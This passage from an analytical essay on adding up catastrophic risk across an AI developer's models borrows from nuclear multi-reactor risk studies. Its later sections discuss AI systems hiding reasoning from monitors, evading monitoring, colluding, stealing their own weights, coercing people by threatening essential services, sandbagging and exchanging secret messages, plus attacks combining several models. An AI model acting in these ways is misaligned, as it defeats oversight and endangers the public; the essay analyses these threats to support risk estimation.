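Seabrook suggests that harm can grow faster than that. If damage to both cores did four times as much harm as damage to one, expected harm in the example would be 10% higher than with independent reactors. If it did twenty times as much, expected harm would be 90% higher. Whether shared accidents dominate the risk therefore depends on both how often they happen and how much worse they are.

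### How the NRC assessed a two-reactor site

The NRC's commissioners ordered a full Level 3 risk assessment of a whole site in September 2011, six months after Fukushima. The staff studied a working US station with two nearly identical reactors, two connected pools of spent fuel, and dry casks holding older fuel. The draft report on the combined risk, *U.S. NRC Level 3 Probabilistic Risk Assessment Project* (Cooper, Sancaktar and colleagues, 2025), came out in August 2025, almost 14 years after the order. It describes the plant as it was in 2012 and carries a warning not to treat its methods as endorsed for regulation.

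The staff began by searching for anything that could link the two reactors. According to Cooper and Kuritzky, the search covered eight kinds of dependency in three phases.

1. They looked for triggers that could force both reactors to shut down, either immediately or after a while. These were losses of power from outside the site, loss of the cooling-water system, earthquakes, high winds and certain fires, including fires that could spread between units.
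2. They listed what the reactors shared or had in common physically. Only three resources were shared: the switchyards, an alternative source of electricity, and water supplies for extreme accidents. The reactors also had some connected buildings and common portable pumps.
3. They looked for subtler links, such as identical components that might fail for the same reason, common staff and procedures, an accident spreading from one unit to the other, and parts likely to break in the same earthquake.

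The staff judged the two reactors "loosely coupled", except in earthquakes and some fires. The single-reactor models, which allowed for common failures within one reactor, already included most of the components the staff considered likely to fail together. The only group they added was the steam-driven emergency feedwater pumps, one at each reactor.

The next step was to give each link a coupling factor, meaning the probability that something fails at the second reactor given that its counterpart has failed at the first. There was too little data on failures across reactors to measure these factors, so the staff picked general values that they considered cautious:

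| Link between the reactors | Coupling factor |
|---|---|
| Most failures of identical components | 0.2 |
| Very large groups of identical components, such as some in the cooling-water system | 1.0 |
| Certain recovery actions, such as restoring outside power | 1.0 |
| Damage from the same earthquake, in the simplest cases | 1.0 |

A factor of 1.0 means that if the failure happens at one reactor, it always happens at the other.

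The staff then calculated the multi-unit frequency. A reactor model contains a long list of cutsets, each of which is a minimal combination of events that leads to core damage, such as an earthquake followed by the failure of two particular generators. In most cases a few hundred cutsets made up 95% of the core damage frequency. For each one, the staff calculated:

frequency for both reactors = frequency for one reactor × share of triggers that hit both × (c + d − c × d)

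Here c is the coupling factor, and d is the chance that the trigger would cause core damage at the second reactor without the link. The last term avoids counting the same outcome twice.

In an invented example, a cutset damages one reactor once in a million years, and 40% of its triggers also hit the other reactor. If c is 0.2 and d is 0.001, both reactors suffer core damage about 8 times in 100 million years. Coincidence alone would cause this only 0.04 times in the same period, so even a fairly weak link makes it about 200 times more frequent.

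The formula is deliberately simple and tends to overestimate. If a cutset needs two failures and only one of them is linked to the other reactor, the formula can count both reactors as damaged without requiring the unlinked failure to occur at the other reactor too.

### The NRC's results

The core damage frequency was 12.5 in 100,000 per year of operation for each reactor, and 1.3 in 100,000 for damage to both. About 10% of the accidents at each reactor therefore involved the other, close to the fraction in the worked example and somewhat below Seabrook's. The frequency of at least one accident at the site was 23.7 in 100,000. If the reactors had been independent, both would have suffered core damage in the same year only about 1.6 times in 100 million years. The estimate of 1.3 in 100,000, which allows for shared causes, is more than 800 times higher.

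Earthquakes produced 53% of the multi-unit frequency, loss of cooling water 25%, loss of outside power 14%, high winds 6% and fires 2%. Common triggers weren't necessarily the most dangerous ones. The last column here comes from dividing the NRC's frequency for damage to both cores by its frequency for the trigger:

| Trigger affecting both reactors | Frequency per year | Chance that both cores are damaged |
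|---|---|---|
| Failure of the power grid | 6.2 in 1,000 | 0.016% |
| Loss of cooling water | 3.5 in 100,000 | 9% |
| Weak earthquake (0.1–0.3 g) | 1.6 in 1,000 | 0.005% |
| Strong earthquake (0.7–0.9 g) | 1.3 in 100,000 | 14% |
| Very strong earthquake (1.1–1.5 g) | 1.9 in a million | 90% |

(The unit g is the acceleration due to gravity, used here to measure how hard the ground shakes.) An average coupling for the site would hide most of this variation, because the reactors behave almost independently in a grid failure but almost like one reactor in a very strong earthquake.

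The earthquake results depend partly on the assumption that similar structures at both reactors fail together. Cooper and Kuritzky tested this in preliminary calculations and didn't think it exaggerated the result much. Even if it had doubled the earthquake contribution, the true multi-unit frequency would be about 1 in 100,000, still roughly 600 times what it would be if the reactors failed independently. Rough coupling factors were therefore enough to show that assuming independence was badly wrong, even if they were too imprecise to show whether the right fraction was 8% or 12%.

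These figures cover only reactors running at power. They don't account for the emergency equipment and better pump seals that US plants have adopted since 2012, so the current frequencies are probably lower.

### Where the NRC stopped

The project's final step was meant to estimate integrated site risk, the combined risk of a release from every reactor, pool and cask at the site, but the staff produced only a proof of concept. *NRC-RES’ Sitewide, All Hazards Level 3 PRA Project* (Cooper, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes a single scenario, in which an earthquake of 1.1–1.5 g causes releases from both reactors and both spent fuel pools.

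They chose that strength because it creates the most competition between the pools and the reactors for the same portable equipment, water and workers. The shaking spills water from the pools and damages their liners. Workers have about 10 hours to start refilling the pools and about 22 hours to start spraying water inside the reactors' containment buildings. In a weaker earthquake, the pools could wait for days. In a stronger one, radiation would immediately make the area around the pools too dangerous to enter, so there would be no competition for help.

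The scenario had a frequency of about 3 in 100 million per year. For people living within 10 miles, the resulting yearly risk of cancer death was less than a thousandth of the risk from one reactor at power. That is reassuring about this scenario, but the staff analysed only one earthquake strength and a few types of release, and they estimated the harm by adding the results for the reactors to those for the pools.

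They said they did not calculate the total partly because they lacked some of the inputs, such as the risk of an accident involving one reactor and both pools. They also thought the total would provide no new insights, whereas studying combined accidents had provided some.

The second reason makes sense for an engineer looking for something to fix, because adding up known risks doesn't reveal a new weakness. It is less convincing for someone who lives nearby and wants to know how dangerous the site is. The NRC's own figures for the pools and both reactors, at power and shut down, add up to roughly a 0.15 in a million chance per year that someone within 10 miles will die of cancer because of an accident. The US goal is no more than 2 in a million. The sum leaves out earthquakes and fires during shutdowns, but the site would still meet the goal if the total risk were ten times higher.

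### Six reactors in South Korea

South Korea has more reason than most countries to study whole sites. In 2018 it had 23 working reactors at only four of them. Cho and colleagues modelled a site with six identical reactors, all at full power, and calculated how many cores would be damaged in accidents with different triggers:

| Cores damaged | Loss of cooling water | Loss of outside power | Tsunami | Earthquake |
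|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 98.0% | 92.1% | 41.6% | 48.6% |
| Two | 1.6% | 7.1% | 0.6% | 17.7% |
| Three to five | About 0.3% | About 0.8% | 1.9% | 23.1% |
| Six | Negligible | Negligible | 55.9% | 10.6% |

The results in the tsunami column fall into two groups, depending on whether the wave rises above the ground the reactors stand on. A wave that stays below that level almost always damages at most one reactor, while a higher wave floods all six. Accidents caused by a tsunami damage 3.9 cores on average, but hardly any of them damage close to that number.

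For earthquakes, Cho and colleagues assumed a correlation of 0.3 between similar parts at different reactors. Earlier work on the same model had found that more reactors are damaged when the correlation is higher. The NRC assumed full correlation in its simplest cases. Neither team had the data to measure the right value, so the Korean result of 10.6% for all six reactors partly reflects the correlation that was assumed.

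More damaged cores also mean more chances for radioactive material to escape. If each damaged reactor independently had a 30% chance of losing its containment, the chance of at least one of six losing it would be 1 − 0.7^6, or 88%. In the model, every containment held in about 26% of tsunami accidents with one damaged core, but in 0.2% of those with six.

The size of the calculation is another obstacle. If a reactor has 100 ways to reach core damage and each can develop in 10 ways, it has 1,000 possible accidents. Six such reactors have about 1,000^6, or a billion billion, combinations. Cho and colleagues therefore worked out how an accident develops at one reactor and reused the result for all six. To do this, they had to assume that a severe accident at one reactor doesn't physically affect the others.

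### Effects that are still hard to model

That assumption excludes much of what happened at Fukushima, where explosions and radiation from one reactor interfered with work at others. Higo and Miura say there is still no established method for including such effects, and they propose one that follows them step by step. For example, analysts would work out the probability that a hydrogen explosion breaks a water hose at the next reactor from how likely the explosion is, how far and how hard it would throw debris, and how strong an impact the hose could withstand. The method can combine detailed simulation of some steps with engineers' judgement about others, but uncertain steps still make the resulting probability uncertain.

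People and organisations are also hard to model. NRC staff noted that the reactors in their study shared training and procedures, which could help or hurt, and reported a general belief that the effect was positive. This is plausible, since workers who know one reactor can help at the other.

The record of past problems suggests more caution. Kim and colleagues describe a study of 4,207 event reports that US plants sent to the NRC between 2000 and 2011. About 9% of the reports (391) involved more than one reactor. The most common link between reactors was organisational (41% of the 391), ahead of shared equipment (28%). Typical organisational links were a wrong procedure copied to every reactor, a misread requirement and bad advice from a supplier.

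Most of those reports describe weakened defences rather than accidents, so the 9% isn't an estimate of how often two cores would be damaged. The reports also don't count the times when common training prevented a problem. But they show that mistakes by the people who run the reactors can affect more than one of them, even when each has its own pumps and generators, so inspecting only the equipment would miss many of these links.

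### Goals for a reactor and goals for a site

After Fukushima, international bodies began to extend risk assessment to whole sites. In 2019 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published what it called the first attempt to expand the existing method to several reactors, along with a proposed set of site-level measures. *Multi-unit Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (IAEA, 2023) added a more detailed methodology with worked examples. The agency's revised general guidance, *Development and Application of Level 1 Probabilistic Safety Assessment*, also covers accidents at several reactors and in spent fuel pools.

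National goals have changed less. Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp (2026), in *Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment*, summarise a survey of more than twenty national organisations by a working group of the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency. All the numerical goals for core damage in the survey are per reactor-year. Some countries also have goals for harm to the public, and these vary in what they count:

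| Country | Regulator's goal for core damage | Goals for harm to the public |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year | Limits on the yearly risk of death for people living near a plant |
| Canada | 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, for new plants | None listed |
| United Kingdom | None listed | Risk of death for people off-site and risk of 100 deaths, both for the whole site; accident doses for each facility |
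| South Korea | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year for existing plants, 1 in 100,000 for new ones | Risk of early and later deaths, for each reactor |

The UK comes closest to limiting a site's total risk. For an accident that kills 100 people, the regulator sets a basic level of 1 in 100,000 per year and a more ambitious objective of 1 in 10 million. Both targets apply to the whole site, so the risk from any reactor the operator adds counts towards them. They guide the regulator's decisions and are not absolute limits, but they give the operator a reason to consider all its reactors together. A cap on an AI developer's total risk would give it the same reason to consider all its models together.

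The US goals for harm to the public could work in a similar way, since someone living near a plant faces the risk from every reactor there. In practice, the NRC mostly uses them to set limits on core damage and large releases for each reactor. A second reactor can nearly double a neighbour's risk without either reactor exceeding its limits. In 2005 the risk analyst Karl Fleming argued for applying the public goals to the whole site. Kim and colleagues say that the NRC accepted this in principle in a framework for new types of reactor, but didn't show how to calculate the combined risk.

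According to an OECD summary of national developments, Canada has widened the assessments it requires of operators to include effects on several reactors. At the time, Canada had not set a numerical goal for whole sites, and its regulator was still working out what to expect from full-site assessments. Canadian plant owners had proposed their own goals in 2014, including a core damage frequency for the site.

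Some countries also limit changes to reactors. In the Czech Republic, an operator may make a change if it adds less than 5 in a million per reactor-year to the core damage frequency, but not if the total frequency of fuel damage, including in the spent fuel pool, is above 1 in 10,000. The ceiling on the total stops many small changes from adding up to a large risk, but it applies to each reactor separately, so it doesn't limit how many reactors a site may have.

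The survey suggests that regulators found site risk worth studying but hard to turn into a rule, which may be sensible given how uncertain the estimates are. Regulators therefore have little experience enforcing a numerical limit on a whole site, so supporters of a developer-wide cap can borrow the nuclear industry's methods more easily than its rules.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Some of the lessons apply to AI because they don't depend on how a reactor works. When failures share a cause, several systems are much more likely to fail in the same year than if their failures were independent. A risk estimate for one system may also rely on help that won't be available when several have problems at once. If two AI models started to misbehave in the same week, for example, the same few people might have to investigate both.

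The comparison with nuclear sites also applies to organisational mistakes. Anthropic's 11-month gap in classifiers for contractor traffic resembles a bad procedure at a nuclear site more than a broken pump.

The nuclear figures, such as the finding that 10% of accidents involved both reactors, are not evidence that AI models have the same overlap. The 10% figure depended on the earthquakes, winds and equipment at one site, and even within the six-reactor study in South Korea, results differed greatly between hazards.

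Reactor analysts also have much better data than AI developers. They have decades of records on pumps, valves and diesel generators, measurements of earthquakes, and thousands of event reports. They still had to make general guesses about how failures at different reactors are linked, because failures that affect several reactors are rare. AI developers have few serious incidents to learn from, and their models change so quickly that last year's failures may be little help in predicting this year's.

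Reactors stay in one place, so engineers can usually tell which ones an earthquake or a flood would reach. But copies of one AI model can run in many data centres, and a thief could take the model's weights somewhere the developer can't monitor. Running two models with the same weakness in different places doesn't protect them from it, although distance does protect one reactor from a fire at another.

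The shared equipment at a nuclear site is also mostly visible, so the NRC staff could list the switchyards, water supplies and connected buildings from the station's plans. Some links between AI models, such as a shared filter or monitoring team, are just as easy to find, but others come from training and don't appear on any diagram.

The threats also differ, because a person who wants help with a weapon can try several models and use whichever one gives it, while an earthquake strikes regardless of which reactor is weakest. Misaligned models might even act together. Both possibilities are hard to include in a calculation where a trigger occurs at a known frequency and equipment then either works or fails.

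Perhaps the most practical difference is that AI developers' portfolios change much faster than nuclear plants. The NRC could publish an analysis in 2025 of a plant as it was in 2012 because the two reactors were still there. An AI developer's portfolio would have changed many times in those years. A full calculation like the NRC's would be out of date before anyone finished it, so a developer would need a much quicker version.

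Tyrväinen and colleagues designed their method for analysts with limited time. They recommend starting with the links between units and dropping the unimportant ones before calculating anything in detail. They say the search for links doesn't require a PRA. A developer could therefore list the filters, staff, training data and access controls its models share without first estimating any model's risk. The NRC staff found only three shared physical resources at the two reactors they studied, and a developer's list would probably be much longer.

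## Whether the risks of several AI systems can be added

A developer can put limits on its total risk before it knows how its systems are linked. The chance of at least one catastrophe can't be lower than the largest single risk, because a catastrophe from the riskiest system is enough by itself. It can't be higher than the sum of the risks either. For two systems, A and B:

chance of a catastrophe from A or B = chance from A + chance from B − chance from both

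Simple addition leaves out the last term, so it counts the cases where both cause a catastrophe twice. The sum is therefore either right or too high, and the same goes for any number of systems:

largest single risk ≤ chance of at least one catastrophe ≤ sum of the risks

If ten systems each have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance that at least one does is between 0.1% and 1.0%. It is 0.1% if all ten always cause a catastrophe in the same year, and 1.0% if no two ever do. If the systems fail independently, it is almost 1.0%, and any tendency to fail together lowers it. A developer that adds its systems' risks therefore won't understate the overall risk, as long as the systems can't do more together than they can separately.

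The chance that two or more systems cause a catastrophe is much harder to estimate. In the same example, it could be anywhere from zero to 0.5%. It reaches the maximum if the systems form five pairs and the two systems in each pair always fail together. Assuming independence gives 0.0045%, less than a hundredth of the maximum. That assumption therefore gives a cautious estimate of the chance of at least one catastrophe, but may greatly understate the chance of a second.

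Expected harms are easier to combine, because they can be added even when the systems' failures are linked. If each catastrophe in the example kills 1,000 people, ten systems that always fail together have a 0.1% chance a year of causing 10,000 deaths. That is 10 expected deaths a year, the same as for independent systems. This is an advantage of defining risk as total expected harm, as Anthropic did for misalignment in August.

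However, the sum is accurate only if one system's harm doesn't change another's. If two models help the same attacker kill 1,000 people, and each model's figure includes those deaths, the sum will be 2,000. If two separate attacks overwhelm hospitals in the same week, the death toll may be higher than the sum.

Developers mostly test one model at a time, but the public is exposed to all of them at once. A model's risk may change when other models are available, because someone seeking to misuse them can choose between them or combine them, and because the developer can learn from one model's failure before another fails.

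### What one developer's models share

The more often systems fail together, the further their total risk falls below the sum of their individual risks, and models from one developer could fail together for many reasons.

Some of these reasons come from training. The April report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), describes a technical error that let the code that calculates rewards see the model's written reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. Anthropic tries to avoid this, since a model that earns rewards for how its reasoning looks may learn to leave incriminating thoughts out of it, and the company's monitors read that reasoning. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, it went unnoticed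 for a long time, and an earlier error had also exposed Opus 4.6's reasoning. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, meaning the written reasoning.)

Anthropic doesn't know how much the error changed the models, but it considers it plausible that the error affected their ability to keep secrets. If so, all three models could share a weakness in the behaviour that Anthropic relies on to notice other weaknesses.

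Models can also inherit behaviors from earlier models. Early in training, Mythos Preview learned from transcripts of earlier Claude models, which had learned from still earlier ones. Anthropic traces this chain back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. A behavior could therefore persist for several generations after the developer removes its original cause.

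Anthropic has cited its earlier models' good record as evidence about a new model, but this argument works only if the models are alike. Anthropic gave it less weight for Mythos Preview, where the jump in capability was larger. If the models are alike, though, a dangerous trait that tests missed in one is probably in the others too. A developer therefore can't use the similarity as evidence that a new model is safe and then treat the models' risks as independent when it calculates the total.

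Shared safeguards also link the risks of different models, as with the gap in classifiers for contractor traffic, and monitoring could fail in a similar way. A METR staff member spent three weeks looking for ways around Anthropic's monitors, which in April ran on Opus 4.6. The monitors caught most of the attacks that models generated, but almost none of those that used the best strategy a person had devised. Anthropic thinks Mythos Preview is unlikely to exploit the monitors' weaknesses reliably unless someone describes them to it. But a description that leaked into training data could reach several models, all of which would be subject to the same monitors.

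The audits that developers run before release can also miss the same problem in several models. Anthropic tested its audit on a model it had deliberately trained to put flaws into code, but only once the model had used the same memory file in several sessions. The audit missed this behaviour, though it had succeeded in three earlier exercises. It would presumably have missed the same trait in any other model. Anthropic's monitoring did detect the harmful behaviour, which is a good reason to have safeguards that work in different ways.

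Models from the same developer can share security and staff. Anthropic protects its most sensitive model weights with one security programme, designed to stop most attackers other than states. A thief who got past it might be able to take more than one model. Anthropic's employees decide how much effort to put into investigating each incident, so two serious incidents at once could stretch them, as accidents at several reactors stretched the staff at Fukushima.

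Finally, developers use models to build and check other models. Claude models graded, monitored and scored Mythos Preview during its training and evaluation. Anthropic considered whether these models might cooperate to hide signs of misalignment and judged this unlikely. Its researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts, including some chosen without using the models' scores, and found few important misses and no sign of deliberate tampering. Anthropic also tested whether a model monitoring another copy of itself would overlook bad behaviour, and saw nothing concerning. That test was small and probably not very realistic, and another Claude model did most of the grading.

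### Do models make the same mistakes?

An honest checker can still miss another model's errors because it may make the same ones. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same errors, using answers from more than 350 models. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

| Set of multiple-choice questions | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
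|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Two models from the same company agreed more often than two from different companies, by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face. These figures are adjusted for the models' accuracy and, on Hugging Face, for other features such as architecture. More accurate models also agreed more with each other, even when their companies and architectures differed. The models date from 2025 or earlier, but this pattern suggests that newer ones may be more alike.

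These figures cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they are not coupling factors like those in the NRC's reactor study. Wrong answers to exam questions are also very different from catastrophes, and some of the agreement may come from questions with one especially tempting wrong answer. The study is still good evidence against assuming that two models fail independently just because they have different names, or even different developers.

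It also showed that a model marking other models' answers tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. A developer that uses its best model to check its weaker ones could therefore underestimate their errors.

In another test, Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated companies that each interview the top quarter of applicants for a job. If 20 companies ranked the applicants at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview (0.75^20). When each company used a randomly chosen language model, around 20% got none. Employers would want part of that gap, because a poor match should rank low everywhere. Even so, when several models judge the same case, multiplying their individual rejection rates can greatly underestimate the chance that they all reject it.

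The same multiplication applies to safety checks. If two monitors each miss 10% of dangerous actions (an invented figure) and their misses are independent, 1% of dangerous actions will get past both. If the second monitor instead misses half of what the first one misses, 5% will get past both. Similarly, Anthropic thinks models that rarely misbehave can help supervise other models, provided their alignment failures are independent.

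### One flaw in ten models

An example with invented numbers can show how a shared flaw affects the total. A developer has ten models and thinks there is a 10% chance that its training method has a serious flaw. If the flaw exists, each model has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe this year, independently of the others. If it doesn't, the models are safe. Each model's risk is then 10% of 5%, or 0.5%.

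With the flaw, the chance that at least one model causes a catastrophe is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40.1%. Multiplying by the 10% chance of the flaw gives 4.0%. For comparison, here are ten independent models that also have a risk of 0.5% each:

| | Independent models | Possible shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| At least one catastrophe | 4.9% | 4.0% |
| Two or more | 0.11% | 0.86% |
| Three or more | 0.0015% | 0.12% |
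| Expected number | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The shared flaw slightly lowers the chance of at least one catastrophe, but makes two or more about eight times as likely and three or more about 80 times as likely. Testing each model by itself wouldn't reveal the difference, because each has a 0.5% risk in both cases.

They also wouldn't show whether the flaw was likely and mild or unlikely and severe. Each row here again gives every model a risk of 0.5%:

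| Chance that the flaw exists | Risk per model if it does | At least one catastrophe | Two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 4.8% | 0.21% |
| 10% | 5% | 4.0% | 0.86% |
| 2% | 25% | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| 0.5% | 100% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

As the flaw becomes rarer and more severe, the chance of at least one catastrophe falls from close to the sum of the models' risks to the risk of a single model. But in the bottom two rows, most years with any catastrophe have several.

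Whether the models' risks are independent or come from a shared flaw also affects how a developer should spend its safety budget. In the example, if the risks were independent, making one model perfectly safe would remove about a tenth of the total. If they all came from one possible flaw, finding and fixing it would remove all of the risk, so the developer might do better to look for errors in its training method than to test each model a little more thoroughly.

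### One attacker, several models

The example suits accidents and misalignment better than misuse. Someone who wants help with a weapon needs only one model to provide it, so adding the models' risks can count the same attack several times.

Suppose there is a 1% chance this year that a capable attacker will look for help, and that each of two models has a 30% chance of giving enough help for an attack to succeed. These numbers are also invented. With only one of the models on offer, the risk would be 0.3%. With both, it depends on how much their weaknesses overlap:

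- If both models fail on exactly the same requests, the risk is still 0.3%.
- If their failures are independent, the attacker has a 51% chance of getting help from at least one, and the risk is 0.51%.
- If they never fail on the same requests, the risk is 0.6%, the full sum.

The risks of ten such models would add up to 3.0%, but the total risk can't exceed the 1% chance that the attacker exists. So for misuse, the total also can't be higher than the chance that someone attempts an attack. If a developer has many similar models, this limit can be much lower than the sum.

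One way to avoid double counting is to start with the attackers rather than the models, as Anterola and colleagues do in their estimates for cyberattacks. A developer could estimate the number of attempts once, then estimate how likely each is to succeed given everything the developer offers. The first estimate would have to account for the fact that a wider choice of models might encourage more people to try.

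Anterola and colleagues face a similar problem when they add up the risks from different types of attack, because stolen passwords can lead to a ransomware attack, and a break-in at a supplier can lead to extortion of its customers. They suggest that a more developed version of their method would map how one attack leads to another and estimate the probability of each final outcome. A developer could include its AI models in such a map and show where several of them could lead to the same attack.

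When models can substitute for each other, their increments can add up to less than the total risk. If two models fail on exactly the same requests, withdrawing either one leaves the risk at 0.3%, so the developer could truthfully say that each adds nothing while the other is available. Two competing companies could use marginal risk to defend themselves in the same way. A developer that reports increments should therefore also report the total, or nobody may take responsibility for the risk the models share.

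### Models that do more together

The combined risk of several models can also be greater than the sum of their individual risks. An attack usually takes several steps, and an attacker can use a different model for each. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, showed experimentally that people can misuse models in combination even when each model is safe by itself.

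In a hypothetical case, an attacker must complete two steps. The first is technically difficult but looks innocent, and the second is easy but obviously malicious. Model A is very capable and has strict filters, while Model B is older and has loose filters.

| Help used | Step 1 succeeds | Step 2 succeeds | Whole attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A only | 80% | 5% | 4% |
| Model B only | 10% | 60% | 6% |
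| A for step 1, B for step 2 | 80% | 60% | 48% |

The combined figure is nearly five times the sum of the separate ones. This is consistent with the rule that the total can't exceed the sum, because the tests of A and B alone leave out attacks that need both. If each model's figure included the attacks in which it did only one step, the sum would be an upper limit on the total again, though a loose one.

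This kind of pairing could easily occur in one developer's portfolio. In February, for example, an attacker could have used both Opus 4.6 and the less protected Sonnet 4. Ten systems make 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, so a developer can't test all of them extensively. It could start by testing its most capable model together with the ones that refuse least.

The second model could also come from outside the developer's portfolio. Someone could do the malicious step with a model that anyone can download, in which case withdrawing the developer's older model would help very little. To understand what its newest model makes possible, the developer would also have to test it alongside models from other companies.

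Models might also combine without a human attacker. Clymer and colleagues describe three ways for many AI systems to cause a catastrophe that one could not:

- They could act at the same time, for example by launching many cyberattacks to steal their own weights before the developer can react.
- They could threaten to stop running hospitals, power grids or other services that people depend on.
- They could pool what they know, so that a large group develops a biological weapon that no single system could.

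This is hard to test, because a developer can't realistically train a thousand systems to take over a simulated company. Clymer and colleagues suggest measuring how the quality of the systems' work on a dangerous problem changes as a group grows from 10 to 100 to 1,000. They acknowledge that the systems might deliberately do badly in larger groups, but they think a developer could catch extreme cases by checking a random sample of outputs. The developer could also estimate how many secret messages the systems could exchange before someone noticed, since many of these plans would require a lot of communication.

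The developer would then have to judge whether so many systems would ever misbehave together. They might if a jailbreak (an input that gets a model to ignore its safeguards) also made each model pass it on to others. To make such a jailbreak less likely to spread, a developer could limit communication between its systems, quarantine any that misbehave, or try to ensure that they don't all have the same vulnerabilities. The last option conflicts with using the same training methods and filters for every system, which is the cheapest way to run a portfolio.

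### When the developer reacts to a failed attempt

In the ten-model example, the models run for the whole year whatever happens. Clymer and colleagues argue that a real developer that caught one system competently trying to copy its own weights to an outside server would probably watch all similar systems more closely or shut them down. The first failed attempt would then make later ones less dangerous. This is one of several reasons they give why the formula for independent systems is the wrong model of the risk from systems that act separately.

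They consider a deliberately extreme policy, in which the developer withdraws all its AI systems as soon as it catches a clear and competent attempt to cause a catastrophe, and redeploys them only after it has a newly approved safety case. They apply this policy to systems acting without help from a malicious user. A catastrophe then happens only if an attempt succeeds before the developer catches one.

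Let s be the chance that an attempt succeeds and c the chance that the developer catches it first. An attempt can also fail without anyone noticing, with probability 1 − s − c. If the attempts are independent and can continue indefinitely, an unnoticed failure puts everyone back where they started. The chance P that some attempt eventually succeeds before one is caught is therefore:

P = s + (1 − s − c) × P

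Subtracting (1 − s − c) × P from both sides leaves (s + c) × P = s, so:

P = s / (s + c)

Fewer attempts can only lower this chance, so s / (s + c) is an upper limit, assuming at least one attempt takes place. If there is only a 10% chance of at least one attempt, the limit on the overall risk is a tenth as high.

Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success and a 20% chance of getting caught (both invented). The upper limit is 1/21, or about 4.8%:

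| Number of attempts | Chance of a catastrophe if the developer never reacts | If it withdraws everything after catching one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 4.3% |
| 100 | 63% | 4.8% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 4.8% |

More systems making more attempts would eventually make a catastrophe almost certain if the developer did not react to the attempts it caught. When the developer does react, the risk levels off after a few dozen attempts. A developer that is good at catching attempts and acts on them can therefore run many more systems than one would estimate by adding their risks.

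The shared flaw also looks less bad under this policy. If one model makes an attempt because of a flaw in its training, and the developer catches it, the developer learns that the other nine may have the same flaw. Sharing a flaw makes several catastrophes more likely, but it also makes the warning more useful, because if the flaws were unrelated, fixing the first would do nothing about the others.

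However, the attempts may not be independent. Clymer and colleagues point out that a system that fails without getting caught could learn about the safeguards and do better next time. If every attempt after the first had a 2% chance of success and a 10% chance of getting caught, the limit in the example would rise from 4.8% to about 14%. To allow for this, they suggest giving systems a generous number of practice attempts in tests before measuring how often the systems succeed.

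The systems may also act too quickly for the developer to respond. If 100 of them each made one attempt at the same moment, the chance of at least one success would be 63%, the same as with no policy. Late detection, as with the break-ins by Anthropic's models, has a similar effect because other attempts may already have taken place. In the formula, c should count only the attempts the developer catches soon enough to stop the next one.

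Anthropic gives a reason to expect more than one chance to catch a misaligned model. Suppose the model decides independently, at each of n good opportunities, whether to attack. Even if it chose the rate most likely to produce exactly one attack, which is 1/n, the chance of exactly one would be only:

(1 − 1/n)^(n − 1)

This is 44% for three opportunities and falls towards 37% as the number grows. The model would therefore be more likely to attack at least twice or not at all than exactly once. Anthropic makes an exception for a first attack that changes the model's weights or instructions to discourage further attacks. The argument also doesn't help if the first attack succeeds.

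### How strongly developers react

The formula depends as much on how the developer responds to incidents as on what it observes. In August 2026, OpenAI responded to an incident involving its models by strengthening safeguards across its research infrastructure. It tightened alignment requirements throughout a model's life, built more isolated sandboxes, restricted internet access and put much more computing power into monitoring models' reasoning. It gave the capabilities of its forthcoming Astra model as a separate reason for these measures. The measures extended well beyond the system that caused the incident, as Clymer and colleagues expected, but they were less drastic than withdrawing every model.

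Anthropic expects its investigations to lead to measures such as reversing any damage, searching for similar actions and changing how it trains models. It is more likely to assign a large team to a major problem than to a rare failure with no clear path to serious harm. This is a sensible use of limited staff, but a warning of a catastrophe might look like a rare, harmless failure at first. Anthropic also hasn't evaluated how well its investigations catch misaligned models or find effective fixes.

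The limit is higher if the developer responds weakly to the attempts it catches. If it acted effectively on only half of them, the useful value of c in the example would fall from 20% to 10%, and the limit would nearly double to 1/11, or about 9.1%. A developer that relies on this effect should publish what kind of incident would lead it to restrict or withdraw its other models.

Warnings can also pass between companies, as they did from OpenAI to Anthropic, so a failed attempt at one developer may reduce the risk at another. Neither developer's total would reflect this unless that developer considered how it would respond to a competitor's incident.

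### What a developer could publish

Here is how a developer might present the risk from four systems in a short report. All the numbers are invented.

| System or result | Risk for the next year |
|---|---|
| Older public model | 0.2% |
| Newest public model | 0.1% |
| Fine-tuned model for one customer | 0.05% |
| Internal research model | 0.3% |
| Total, for any amount of overlap | 0.3% to 0.65% |
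| Total, best estimate | 0.6% |
| Increment from the newest public model | 0 to 0.1 percentage points (best estimate 0.05) |

Each of the first four figures is the risk that one system would pose by itself. The total ranges from the internal model's risk to the sum of all four. Without the newest public model, the range would be 0.3% to 0.55%.

The report would also have to state what the developer assumed about how the risks depend on each other. For the best estimate, the developer assumed that half of the newest model's risk comes from attackers who would otherwise succeed with the older model, and that the risks don't overlap in any other way. It also assumed that the older model stays in service, that the systems can't do more together than separately, and that the developer won't react to failed attempts. If tests showed that attackers could combine two of the models, the report would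 need another line for that risk, and the total could rise above 0.65%.

The range may be enough to make a decision. The total risk would be below a limit of 0.7% however much the risks overlapped, and above a limit of 0.25% even if they overlapped completely. If the limit were 0.5%, the developer would have to show that overlap reduces the sum by at least 0.15 percentage points, and its own best estimate suggests that the reduction is smaller.

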